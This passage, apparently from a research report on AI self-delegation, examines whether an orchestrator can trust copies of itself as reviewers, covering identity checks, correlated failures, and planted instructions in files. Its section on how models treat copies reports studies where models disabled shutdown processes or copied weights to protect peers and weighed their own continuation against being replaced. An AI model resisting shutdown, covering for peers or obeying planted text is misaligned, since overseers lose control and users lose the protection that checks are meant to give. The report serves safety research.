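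Shared weights may lower the chance of an error when the model is good at the task. But if the checker is also a copy, they may lower the share of errors the check catches, since copies tend to miss the same things. In this example the damage from an error varies by a factor of 2,000, and shared weights are unlikely to change the chance of an error or the share caught by nearly as much. The effort of checking is therefore mainly a reason to choose what to check by how much damage an error could do. In one of South's proposals, the system allows routine, low-risk actions automatically and asks a person about unusual ones.

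### How an instance could tell that it is dealing with a copy

So far the orchestrator has simply known that the reviewer is a copy. In practice this is hard to establish.

Anyone can write "I am another instance of Claude, working for the same user", and an attacker can put it on a web page. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and the same suspicion makes sense for claims that a message comes from another instance of Claude. They allow Claude to be less wary when unverified text asks for more caution instead of less. If a supposed copy says "stop and check with the user first", an instance can do that without verifying who sent the message.

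Test questions don't solve the problem either. The orchestrator might ask something that its own model tends to answer in a distinctive way, but an attacker with an account could pass the question to a genuine instance of that model and send back the answer. The counterpart could also be a genuine copy working for the attacker, which would pass any test of this kind.

An orchestrator has better evidence about a subagent that it started itself, but the harness decides which model runs the subagent. Claude Code checks for a model that the parent named when starting the subagent, then one in the subagent's definition, then one in an environment variable, and uses the first it finds. If it finds none, it uses the parent's model. So the subagent is a copy by default, but Anthropic's *Model configuration* and the subagent documentation describe several ways to change that.

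| Situation | Model the subagent runs on | Notice of the change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The built-in search agent starts from a conversation on Fable, the most capable model family in Claude Code | Opus for subscribers, still Fable on cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock | The documentation gives the rule in advance |
| A company's list of permitted models excludes the chosen one | A permitted version from the same family, the environment variable's model or the parent's model | A warning, for subagents directly below an interactive conversation |
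| The model is overloaded or unavailable | The next one on a fallback list, if somebody has set one up | A line at the top of the report |
| A safety classifier flags the request | An older model, if one is available for that category | The API response names the model that answered |

The safety switch matters most for the login review. Opus 5.5 runs with classifiers that mostly flag cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless security work can trigger them. When a subagent's request is flagged, Claude Code by default reruns it on the fallback model without asking. If the user has chosen to decide each time, the subagent fails instead. The fallback model for cybersecurity is Opus 4.8, while the main conversation stays on Opus 5.5. An orchestrator that delegates the login review to a copy could therefore get a different model's judgement, and this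 kind of task is the most likely to cause the switch.

The user can see which model each subagent is running on in Claude Code's task list. In Anthropic's chat product, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. An orchestrator, however, sees only what the harness puts in its context. When a model is unavailable, the line at the top of the report reaches the orchestrator, but it is less clear that a safety switch produces the same line.

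The parent's model can change too. If a classifier flags a request in the main conversation, the session switches to the fallback model and stays there. The parent may then be Opus 4.8, working from a plan that Opus 5.5 wrote earlier in the same context, and any new subagent that inherits the parent's model will also be Opus 4.8.

Some instances in a tree may be copies of each other but not of the root. If the main conversation runs on Opus and a developer puts the reviewer on Haiku, a smaller model, the four verifiers also run on Haiku by default. In terms of weights, they are copies of the reviewer but strangers to the orchestrator.

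### What proof of identity would need

Proof of which model wrote a report has to come from outside the report. Anthropic's API attaches to each response the name of the model that produced it and a record of every attempt, including those that ended in a refusal. A subagent can't change this information through what it writes in its report. The harness would have to pass the information to the orchestrator in a form that the text of a report can't imitate.

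The harness would also have to check every response, because the model can change partway through a task. After a safety switch, the API can send later turns in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The response in which the switch happens contains a marker, but the later responses don't, so a harness that checked only for the marker would wrongly attribute them to the original model. The API may also try the original model again at any time.

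A single response can even come from two models. If a classifier stops a streamed answer halfway, the fallback model continues from the text already written. The first model's name appears at the start of the stream and the second's in a later record, so a harness that read the name only at the start would credit the whole report to the first model.

The model's name also has to be exact. "Opus" means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, so two harnesses could both correctly report "opus" while running different weights. "Claude" is even vaguer, about values as well as skills. Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution for Anthropic's mainline models, and say that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

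When an agent belongs to another company, the orchestrator can't rely on its own harness to identify the model and would need a signed statement. South describes identity tokens that could list an agent's model, provider and version. The company running the agent could enter any model name it liked, so a signature from the company that ran the weights would be stronger evidence. South also notes that identity systems based on control of the infrastructure don't extend naturally to organisations that share no infrastructure.

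A copy still has to prove that it has permission to act. According to South, a token for delegated work should identify both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. When one agent passes work to another, the service at the end of the chain must be able to verify the whole path back to the user. These checks don't require the agents to run on the same model.

Suppose all of it worked, and the orchestrator received unforgeable proof that Opus 5.5 had written every word of the reviewer's report. The proof would be just as valid if the reviewer had followed instructions an attacker had left in a comment in the login code.

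## The view that copies need outside checks because they fail together

Shared weights can also be a reason to rely on a copy less, at least when its job is to check something. A check helps only when it catches something the first instance missed, and a copy has the same blind spots from training. On this view, important work should be checked by something other than a copy, such as another model, a person or an ordinary software test. The argument applies even when no one doubts the copy's intentions.

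Suppose the orchestrator and the reviewer each miss 10% of security bugs. If their misses are independent, 1% of bugs get past both. If they miss exactly the same bugs, 10% get past both and the review adds nothing. The individual error rates aren't enough to work out how many bugs get past both, so someone has to measure how often the two miss the same bug.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) traces the problem of shared failures to N-version programming, which predates language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that separately written versions can still fail together. The problem is harder to avoid with two instances of one model, because they were not developed separately.

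### Two agents, 18,000 tasks

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail on the same task. They used short retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a payment against a watchlist. The first agent handed its output to the second, and ordinary code rather than a model checked whether each agent had met its requirements.

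The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model. The second ran on the same model for 6,000 tasks, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company for another 6,000, and on Google's Gemma 3 12B for the last 6,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting these results.

With the same model in both positions, the first agent failed 39.4% of tasks and the second 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both would have failed on

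0.3943 × 0.3715 ≈ 14.6% of tasks

or about 880 of the 6,000. In fact both failed on 2,177, which is 36.3% and about two and a half times as many. At least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and on 90% of those the other failed as well.

Failing together helps when a job needs both agents to succeed, because their failures fall on the same tasks instead of spoiling up to twice as many. Both copies succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent. Failing together does harm when someone relies on the second agent to protect against the first one's mistakes.

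For that purpose, the useful figure is how often the second agent succeeded when the first had failed, which follows from the published counts.

| Second agent | Tasks the first agent failed | Second agent succeeded anyway | Expected if independent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Same model | 2,366 | 189 (8.0%) | 63% |
| Smaller model, same company | 2,355 | 66 (2.8%) | 49% |
| Another company's model | 2,276 | 289 (12.7%) | 63% |

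Neither the copy nor the other two models succeeded on many of the tasks the first agent failed. Gemma, which failed about as often as Mistral Small overall, succeeded on 12.7% of those tasks, compared with 8.0% for the copy. That is a real improvement but still far below 63%. Ministral did worse than the copy because it failed more than half of all its tasks.

### Shared weights or hard tasks?

Two agents can fail the same task because they have the same blind spot, because the task is hard for any model, or because the first agent's bad output spoiled the second agent's work. When one agent hands work to the other, all three causes can be present at once and are hard to separate.

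Most of Mistral Small's failures when it worked behind a copy of itself seem to have come from the spoiled input it received from the copy. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested Mistral Small behind a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, and its failure rate fell from 37% to 5.9%. Grok failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but Mistral Small failed all 33 of those too.

In a smaller test without the handoff, three agents each received the task separately and never saw one another's output. Each condition had about 1,300 tasks. Two copies both failed on 82.5% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When another company's model replaced one of them, the figure was about 64%. The third agent and one of the others ran on Mistral Small in every condition, and the figure for that pair stayed between 83% and 85%. So copies fail together even when they pass nothing to each other, and replacing one with a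 different model reduces the overlap.

If copies failed independently at rates like those in the handoff test, both would fail on about 24% of the tasks that either one failed. In the test, both failed on 90% of them, an excess of 66 percentage points. When Gemma replaced the second copy, 11 of those points disappeared. If the three separate agents failed about as often, their excess was around 59 points, of which 19 disappeared. Shared weights would then account for roughly a sixth to a third of the excess, and hard tasks, shared prompts and spoiled input for the rest.

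This estimate is rough. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the model changes its ability as well as its identity, and they never tested different models of equal skill. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping training data, so some failures that seem due to a task's difficulty may come from a blind spot most models share. Once the model was different, it didn't reliably matter which company made it.

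Two agents can also fail the same task by making different mistakes. On a finance task, one might miss a name on the watchlist while the other leaves out a required disclaimer. Anyone comparing their answers would see that something was wrong. He and Yu make a related distinction for groups of agents that vote on whether to allow an action. The group stalls if the mistaken agents choose different wrong answers, but if enough of them choose the same one, the action goes ahead with all the required approvals. The 90% figure includes joint failures whether the mistakes match or differ, so it probably overstates how often comparing two copies' answers would reveal nothing.

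An operator can measure how often copies all succeed on the same task. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3%. Using only how often each copy and each pair succeeded, they could guarantee a rate of at least 24.6%, at 95% confidence, without assuming anything about how the failures relate. Adding how often each group of three succeeded raised the guarantee to 41.2%. But the guarantee holds only for those tasks and those versions of the model, so an operator has to measure again after every model update.

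### Three votes that count as little more than one

The obvious response to an unreliable reviewer is to use three and take the majority. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, describe with a simple model what correlation does to such a vote. With probability ρ (rho), all the voters give one shared answer, as if a single agent had voted for everyone. Otherwise each votes independently. This gives

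majority accuracy = ρ × (accuracy of one voter) + (1 − ρ) × (majority accuracy of independent voters)

Suppose the reviewer asks three verifiers whether a suspected bug is real, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. With ρ at 0.9, the majority is right in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 89.6% = 81.0% of cases.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
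| :- | :- | :- |
| One verifier is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 81.0% |
| Majority of a very large number is right | nearly 100% | 82% |
| A unanimous verdict of three is wrong | 1.5% | 19% |

At the higher correlation, the two extra verifiers add one percentage point, and adding more copies never raises the figure above 82%. As the last row shows, a unanimous verdict from highly correlated verifiers is wrong almost as often as a single verifier's. This is dangerous for an orchestrator because three matching reports look like strong evidence, as they would be if the verifiers were independent.

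A ρ of 0.9 is plausible. In the handoff test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the same correlation measure was 0.92 for the two copies and 0.82 for Mistral Small paired with Gemma, though spoiled input raised both figures. Even at 0.82, a majority of three would be right only 81.7% of the time.

Correlation does more damage in a deep tree, where groups of three vote at every level and pass the result up. Some votes also get garbled on the way, for example when a parent misreads a summary. In the model, further levels can help if the voters are independent and garbling reverses fewer than about 17% of votes. With ρ at 0.9, that limit drops to about 2.4%. Above the limit, each further level brings the final answer closer to a coin toss.

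Liu and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations that follow the model's assumptions, not on real agents. Real copies are probably less all-or-nothing, agreeing on clear cases and splitting on borderline ones. If so, a split vote is a useful warning, even if a unanimous vote proves little.

### Different models reading the same bad file

Reviewers can also fail together because they all read the same bad information, and running them on different models doesn't prevent this. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes finding the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action.

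Suppose a deployment needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of them rely on the same out-of-date server log. That one log could produce all three approvals. Adding a sixth reviewer doesn't help if three approvals are still enough. Running the three on models from different companies doesn't help either if they all still rely on that log.

If instead three copies of one model each read a different source, and two must approve, it takes two bad sources to cause a wrong approval. But the copies share the same weights, so a single blind spot in the model affects all three and can cause a wrong approval by itself. Changing the model and changing the sources therefore protect against different faults, and an operator who has done only one may wrongly believe they have both protections.

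The count describes a worst case, in which a fault misleads every reviewer it could reach. In practice, a reviewer may well notice that the log is a week old. The count also depends on somebody knowing where the information came from. Two monitoring services that read the same database can be mistaken for separate sources.

### When a copy grades a copy

Lyu and colleagues had one copy grade another's work using scoring sheets designed to keep grades from rising unless the work improved. They didn't measure how much grades would inflate without that design.

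The parent writes the scoring sheet before the child starts, so it can't fit the criteria to what the child does. As an outside check during training, the system runs the same subtask several times, and a program or an outside model labels each attempt a success or a failure. Training rewards a sheet for scoring the successes above the failures, so giving every attempt a high score isn't rewarded.

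In one variation, Lyu and colleagues added a reward for sheets that merely spread the scores apart, and average success on the crafting game fell from 75% to 66%. This shows why the link to real results matters, since a sheet can spread the scores just as widely while ranking failures above successes.

Training on the outside labels made the copy a good grader. On the second text game, the trained model solved 67.5% of tasks when it made two attempts at each subtask and kept the one it graded higher. It solved 67.3% when Kimi K3, a much larger outside model, chose between the attempts instead. Before this training, choosing between its own attempts had not improved the model's results. The benefit after training was small (the trained model solved 65.1% without choosing, and results varied a good deal between runs), but there was no sign that the outside judge was any better.

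That counts against a strict version of the view, on which a copy can never usefully check another copy. But the training still used tens of thousands of outside checks. An ordinary coding assistant reviewing its own login code may have had no such training for that kind of review, and its user can't easily find out.

### A weaker outsider may not help

Replacing a copy with another model makes errors less correlated, but the new model may be a worse checker. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three different models read the official hazard listings of nine chemical substances, ten times each, and took a majority vote on each hazard statement. The results for the seven substances with more than one statement were as follows.

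| | Wrong runs |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model | 30 of 70 |
| Majority of the three | 1 of 70 |

The vote removed nearly all the errors of the two weaker models but was no better than GPT-5-mini alone. The 70 runs repeated the same seven substances ten times and weren't separate tests, so a difference of one error means little. Still, a team already using the strongest of these models would have had no clear reason to add the others. The Ministral result above suggests the same thing, because a checker that fails half the tasks will seldom correct a better model's mistakes.

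Tunctürk and colleagues also account for mistakes in combining the answers. If that step fails 5% of the time, the whole system fails at least 5% of the time, however many agents vote. Ordinary code counted the votes in their experiment, but in self-delegation the orchestrator usually reads the reports and decides. It has the same weights as the reviewers, so if an outside model finds a hole in the login code and two copies report that the code is fine, the orchestrator may dismiss the finding because of the same mistake that led the copies to miss the hole. An outside check on important work should therefore be able to stop the work without the orchestrator's agreement, or at least report directly to the user.

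### What this means for per-hop skepticism

Correlated failure strengthens the part of the case for per-hop skepticism that says an instance shouldn't accept a claim just because a copy accepted it. The copy's acceptance adds little to what the instance would have concluded anyway, so five copies passing a claim along don't count as five independent confirmations. The high failure rate of Mistral Small when it follows its own copy also suggests that agents often build on bad input instead of repairing it. But correlated failure weakens the case for having the instance judge the claim afresh, because its judgement may add little to the copy's.

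How much a check by another copy adds depends on where the fault is. Every copy shares a fault in the weights, such as a type of bug that the model seldom recognizes. A fault in the context, such as a misunderstanding of the user's request or planted instructions in a file the orchestrator read, comes from one conversation. A fresh copy starts without that conversation, but a fork inherits all of it.

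| Fault | Fresh copy | Fork | Another model, fresh context |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A type of bug the model seldom recognizes | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | May catch it, if it is good at that type |
| A wrong assumption from the earlier conversation | May catch it, unless the task message repeats it | Probably keeps it | May catch it, unless the task message repeats it |
| Planted text in a file the reviewer must read | May fall for it too | Has it already, if the parent read the file | May fall for it too |
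| A slip from the random choice of words | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it |

Planted text belongs partly to both categories, because the text is in the context but a model's tendency to follow it comes from training. A fresh copy protects well if it sees only the proposed action, such as sending customer data to an unknown address, and can check whether a login review would need that. If it has to open the same file, it may follow the same instruction. A different model may be no safer. The DelegateGuard results imply that both open models followed at least 41 of the same 45 planted instructions.

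It matters who does the checking, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a piece of work contains 100 mistakes, 60 from the context and 40 from the weights. A fresh copy catches 70% of the context mistakes that reach it and none of those from the weights.

| Checks in order | Mistakes left |
| :- | :- |
| One fresh copy | 58 |
| Three fresh copies | 42 |
| One fresh copy, then an outsider that catches half of everything | 29 |

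Of the 42 mistakes left after three copies have checked the work, 40 come from the weights, and a hundred more copies wouldn't remove them. A first check by a fresh copy can therefore be well worth running, but a third mostly wastes tokens. Copies do better than in this example if the orchestrator's mistakes come mainly from long, cluttered conversations, and worse if they come mainly from things the model doesn't know.

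Doubt at each hop also has a drawback, because a fresh reviewer lacks the good parts of the conversation as well as the bad ones. In the login example, any new copy that hasn't been told about the ten-minute expiry may report it as a bug, and several copies may do so in the same words. An orchestrator that treated those reports as independent could abandon something the user explicitly asked for. The correlated failure here is a false alarm rather than a missed bug, and the reviewer needs the missing fact, since more reviewers without it could repeat the mistake.

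None of the experiments above compares a fresh copy, a fork and another model on the same finished work, so the table of faults is inferred from how contexts and weights work, not from measured catch rates. A direct test would plant known mistakes in a set of programs. Some would come from a false remark early in the conversation, and others would be of a type the model is known to miss. Each kind of reviewer would check the same programs, and the experimenters would count the planted mistakes it found and its false alarms.

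Rechecking claims at each handoff between agents makes most sense when the checker differs from the sender in a way that matters to the claim. If the claim depends on the conversation, a fresh copy that has the user's original words is probably enough. If it depends on one file, the checker needs a second source. If it depends on the model's own skill, another capable model, a person or a program should check it.

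For the login code, the program could be a test that opens a session, waits eleven minutes and checks that the session no longer works. Neither copy's beliefs about sessions affect how the test runs. But if a copy also wrote the test without knowing about the ten-minute rule, the test may require the session to stay open.

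## Whether models treat copies of themselves differently

The three views concern how an instance should treat a copy, but how models actually treat their copies matters whichever view a developer takes. If a reviewer is lenient with code because a copy wrote it, the review is less useful even when all the roles and permissions are set correctly.

An instance can give a copy special treatment by favouring it, cooperating with it or obeying it, and it may do one without the others. It *favours* a copy if it gives something up, or makes somebody else give something up, for the copy's benefit. It *cooperates* with a copy if each does its part in something that leaves both better off. It *obeys* a copy if it carries out an instruction because the copy gave it. In the login example, a reviewer favours the orchestrator if it hides the orchestrator's mistake, cooperates if it divides the files with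 it, and obeys if it deletes the old user table because the orchestrator asked.

Researchers have measured favouring and cooperating. Obeying matters most for authority, and nobody seems to have measured it for copies in particular.

### Sharing credits with a copy

After OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to distinguish the possible motives for such cooperation. Their paper, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 on an imaginary platform where instances earn credits by doing tasks. Each instance loses 10 credits every round and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between two packages of work that differ in how much they pay it and another instance.

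In the simplest choice, the other instance gets 40 credits or the model gets some other amount. Perrault and Wilder vary that amount until the model is equally likely to pick either package, which gives an exchange rate:

exchange rate = model's own credits at the switching point ÷ 40

If the model switches at 20 credits, the rate is 0.5, which means it values the other instance's credits half as much as its own. At a rate of 1, it values them equally.

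The prompts then described the other instance in different ways. Sol's choices included the following.

| Description of the other instance | Nearest case in delegation | Value of its credits to Sol | Sol lets itself shut down so that the other gets 10,000 credits |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| "Your own continuation", with the same weights and context | The same conversation, resumed | Same as its own | Often |
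| "A fork of you", with the same weights and context | Fork | Same as its own | Almost never |
| Same weights, different history | Fresh subagent | Less than its own | Almost never |
| Different weights, similar goals | Subagent on another model | Same as its own | Almost never |
| Different weights and history | A stranger | Less than its own | Almost never |

The continuation and the fork differ only in name, and both could do the same things for Sol. Perrault and Wilder therefore conclude that Sol's regard for its continuation isn't just a means to some other end. That seems right, but the regard depends on a single word. The standing text of every prompt also mentions "your own continuation" and never mentions forks, which may have strengthened that label's effect.

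Sol's regard for its continuation did not extend to protecting it. Sol also often took 100 credits for itself and let the continuation be shut down, when giving the continuation one credit would have saved it. It seems to have added the two balances together and chosen whichever option gave the larger total.

The third row of the table is the most relevant to delegation, because most subagents start with the same weights as their parent and a fresh context. Sol valued such an instance's credits less than its own and less than those of a different model with similar goals, so shared weights alone mattered less to it than shared goals. The comparison is slightly inexact because some answers for that row came from earlier prompts with different starting balances.

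### Does Sol count on its copies to choose alike?

Copies might also cooperate because they can predict each other. An instance could reason that if it makes a generous choice, its copies will probably do the same.

To see whether models reason this way, Perrault and Wilder told them that they were in an evaluation used for training, that it would run many times, and that each model's reward was its average number of credits. Suppose an instance of Sol can either keep 20 credits or give 40 to a copy, and that instances choose and receive equally often. They would average 10 credits per run if they all kept the credits and 20 if they all gave. A model that expected its copies to follow the same policy should therefore become more generous.

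Sol kept more credits for itself and stopped sacrificing its own instance, even for its continuation. It still placed some value on the credits of its continuation and of models with similar goals, and it still gave its continuation some of the tasks Sol preferred. But it mostly chose its own immediate reward, so Perrault and Wilder doubt that it cooperates by predicting what its copies will do.

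The test was hard, though. According to the prompt, the other instance would not receive the allocation question, so it could not return the favour in the same round. Sol had to work out that it might be the recipient in another run. The reward in the prompt was also the model's own credits, which is close to telling it to keep them. The result shows that Sol doesn't reason this way without a hint, but it doesn't show that Sol can't.

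Fable came closer. In the ordinary setting, it gave copies no special treatment. It valued nearly every counterpart's credits as highly as its own and let itself shut down to keep others running. The main exception was a model that had spent its spare credits on video games. In the evaluation setting, however, Fable valued the credits of its continuation and fork above those of other counterparts. It also became more willing to let these copies shut down for credits, as one would expect from a model maximizing a total across copies. GLM behaved much like Sol.

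Fable's general generosity fits with *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, in which eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another AI from shutdown without being told to. Some disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. They did this more often for cooperative peers, but also for peers they recognized as uncooperative. A reviewer might therefore cover for an orchestrator even if it isn't a copy of the same model.

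Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have firm dispositions here and that framing can change their behaviour a great deal. For example, Sol gave more credits to its counterparts when choices were made public. Sol's explanations may not reveal what drives it either, since its reasoning summaries understated or omitted several shifts in its behaviour. However, that check covered reputation and disapproval of video games, not copies.

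### Being replaced by a copy

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open models about a separate deployment with the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences. Before any extra training, the models identified that deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers.

The five models agreed to shut down and hand their work to an identical replacement in 47% of answers, compared with 58% when the replacement was an unrelated model. The difference comes from one model, Muse-Glimmer, which accepted the identical replacement in 16% of answers and the unrelated one in 93%. The other four averaged 55% for the identical replacement and 50% for the unrelated one. The figures for gpt-oss rest on few answers because it declined to decide in about two-thirds of cases.

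Hao and Ho also proposed making an extra copy that would run alongside the original and not benefit the work. The models approved a copy of themselves in 15% of answers and a copy of an unrelated model in none. Again, nearly all the approvals came from one model, Gemma, which approved 69% of the time, while the others approved 3% of the time or less.

Hao and Ho then trained five versions of each model, each on a different answer to what the word "I" refers to. They used 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs per version, none of which contained wishes, plans or value judgments. The results below are averages over the five models.

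| What training said "I" refers to | Calls an identical deployment itself | Accepts replacement: identical / unrelated | Approves copying: itself / unrelated model |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No extra training | under 1% | 47% / 58% | 15% / 0% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% / 18% | 53% / 29% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% / 28% | 42% / 19% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% / 52% | 43% / 16% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% / 13% | 45% / 25% |
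| This running instance | 0% | 11% / 5% | 24% / 13% |

The "calls itself" column mostly shows that the training worked, because the weights version was trained on pairs in which anything with the same parameters is the same individual. The replacement figures are more interesting because none of the pairs covered whether to accept a replacement. After training, the versions that could count a copy as themselves were much more willing to accept a copy as a replacement and much less willing to accept a stranger.

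The evidence on replication is weaker. Approval of copying an unrelated model also rose, so part of the change is a general tolerance for copying. Approval of self-copying rose in four of the five models, but in Gemma it fell from 69% to 12% or less in every version.

In Hao and Ho's study, a few plain statements about identity were enough to change how models treat copies, and developers make such statements all the time. A model that identifies with its weights would presumably count a fresh subagent as itself, while one that identifies with a running instance would count even a fork as someone else. The study measured only answers to hypothetical choices, with one training run per version, so whether either model would delegate differently remains unknown.

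### Games with copies and strangers

Cooperation is easier to test because economists already have games for it. In a public goods game, players decide each round how much of their money to put in a common pool, which grows and is then split equally. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave each of two players 10 points a round for 20 rounds and multiplied the pool by 1.6. Each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so the pair does best if both contribute everything, but each player does better by keeping its own points.

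In a public goods game, researchers told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. In the two-player games, the opponent was always a different model, so the second statement was false. The label changed average contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10, but not in a consistent direction. When told they were playing themselves, models other than Llama mostly contributed less if instructed to put collective welfare first and more if instructed to maximize their own points.

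After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round, the largest average difference shrank to 1.3 points. When four real instances of Sonnet 4 played each other with the collective instruction, they contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that they were copies, the reverse of what Sonnet had mostly done in the two-player games. Telling models that they are playing copies clearly has some effect, but these results are not enough to predict how it will affect a given pair of agents.

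Other experiments compare real pairs of copies with mixed pairs. The 2026 paper *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that most of the 16 models it covers cooperated with other models about as much as with copies of themselves, or less. Lower cooperation with other models could be favouritism, but it could also arise because a cooperative model's copy is also cooperative, while other models may not be.

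*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation. In its experiments, large models cooperated fully with both their copies and other large models. Cooperation collapsed only when the partner was a small model that defected. In another game, the two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. Of 12 pairings, 11 settled mostly on the outcome preferred by the player in the first seat, whichever model that was. This is consistent with the role view, though that outcome was also listed first.

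### Managers and workers

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a hierarchy to the public goods game. One of the five agents is the manager, who sees what each worker contributes and can punish or reward them. The group holds an election every five rounds. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

Groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. It is tempting to see loyalty among copies here, but the agents normally saw only anonymous labels, so they couldn't have known that they were voting for a copy. Seyedin and colleagues blame split votes, which let the sitting manager win without a majority. The difference may also be luck. If single-model groups replaced managers at the mixed groups' rate of 8.3%, the chance of no change in 27 independent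 elections would be

(1 − 0.083)²⁷ ≈ 10%

In another experiment, one model managed four workers that ran on a different model. Qwen workers contributed tokens in 91% to 95% of rounds under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, compared with 56% to 76% in groups where the manager was also Qwen. Claude workers contributed in every round, but gave only 10 of 20 tokens under a Qwen manager, compared with nearly all 20 under Claude or Grok. Sharing weights with the manager therefore didn't increase contributions from Qwen workers, and it made little difference to Claude workers when the alternative was a Grok manager.

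Telling the mixed groups which model each player ran on had no noticeable effect, but each set-up had only five runs, so a small effect could have been missed. The players also contributed under threat of punishment, which is different from following an instruction.

### Nobody has tested obedience to copies

The closest result on obedience comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which found that a peer agent could lead all 18 tested models into harmful actions, including models that had refused the same requests from other sources. The study compared peer agents with other sources of the request but did not compare copies with other models, so it shows deference to agents in general, not to copies in particular. The agents that gave in were also doing work that the peer had delegated to them, so they may have complied because they were its subordinates.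 There seems to be no published retest on 2026 models.

Some related findings suggest that a label such as "same model" could matter. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models for judgments on moral dilemmas, then presented each model with a different judgment as its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. The models generally moved further toward the different judgment when it was presented as their own. A fork sees its parent's decisions in its context as its own, so it may give a bad decision more weight than a fresh subagent would give the same decision in a task message.

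Wang and Koch also had one instance discuss a dilemma with three others running on the same model. The more capable models kept their positions when a majority disagreed with them but changed them when all three did. The experiment did not test peers from other models, so it can't show whether copies have more influence than any other unanimous group. It also tested persuasion, and an instance can obey an instruction without being persuaded.

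A direct test would give a subagent the same instruction labeled as coming from another instance of the same model, a different model, or a human. The harness would add the label and put the instruction in the same part of the context each time, so that only the label changes. Some instructions should be reasonable ("check the session code as well"), some should exceed the subagent's role ("fix the bug yourself", to a read-only reviewer), and some should be harmful ("delete the access logs"). The experimenters would count how often the subagent complied, asked first, or refused for each label.

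They would need several wordings for the first label, since Sol treated a "continuation" and a "fork" so differently. They should also repeat the test with the instruction inside a returning report, where it has no authority. If the role view describes how models behave, compliance should depend heavily on whether the instruction is in the task message or the report, and very little on the label.

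The test wouldn't cost much. Distinguishing 10% compliance from 15% takes about 680 runs per condition, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Three labels in two places make six conditions, or about 4,100 runs, plus more for the extra wordings. The runs should use many different instructions, because repeating one hundreds of times would mostly show how the model responds to that instruction.

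If labeling a request as coming from a copy made a subagent more likely to comply with reasonable requests, this would do little harm. If it also made the subagent more likely to comply with harmful ones, a harness could omit the label, since a subagent can do its task without knowing which model wrote the task message.

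## Whether trust should fall as the chain of copies grows

In self-delegation, the model decides how many layers of subagents to use while it is working, so the same request may take one hop in one run and three in another. If every subagent is a clone with its parent's role, the tenth in the chain has the same weights, tools and permissions as the first, so any reason to trust it less must come from its distance along the chain.

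### Two rules for a chain of clones

The first rule is plain attenuation, under which the limit on authority can stay the same or fall as the chain grows, but never rise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says the system should check each tool call against what the person originally delegated. That check doesn't depend on depth. Under the overlap formula, too, a clone with an unchanged role keeps its parent's scope.

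*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) is stricter and says scope must "progressively narrow" along a chain. Taken literally, this would remove some scope at every hop, even when the child needs everything its parent has. In one of the paper's examples, a person lets an agent edit proposals but not budgets. If that agent asks a clone to edit a proposal, the clone needs the same scope as the agent. A ceiling allows this and still keeps the clone away from the budgets.

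The second rule takes away 10% of trust at each hop:

trust = 0.9^depth

| Depth of the clone | Authority under a ceiling | Trust with a 10% loss per hop |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Everything its role allows | 0.90 |
| 3 | Everything its role allows | 0.73 |
| 10 | Everything its role allows | 0.35 |

Permission to edit a file is either granted or not, so a harness using the second rule needs trust thresholds, such as 0.8 for editing and 0.3 for reading. A clone could then edit at depth two (0.81) but not at depth three (0.73), and could still read at depth ten. In practice the rule becomes a set of depth limits, one for each kind of action.

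### Flattening the tree

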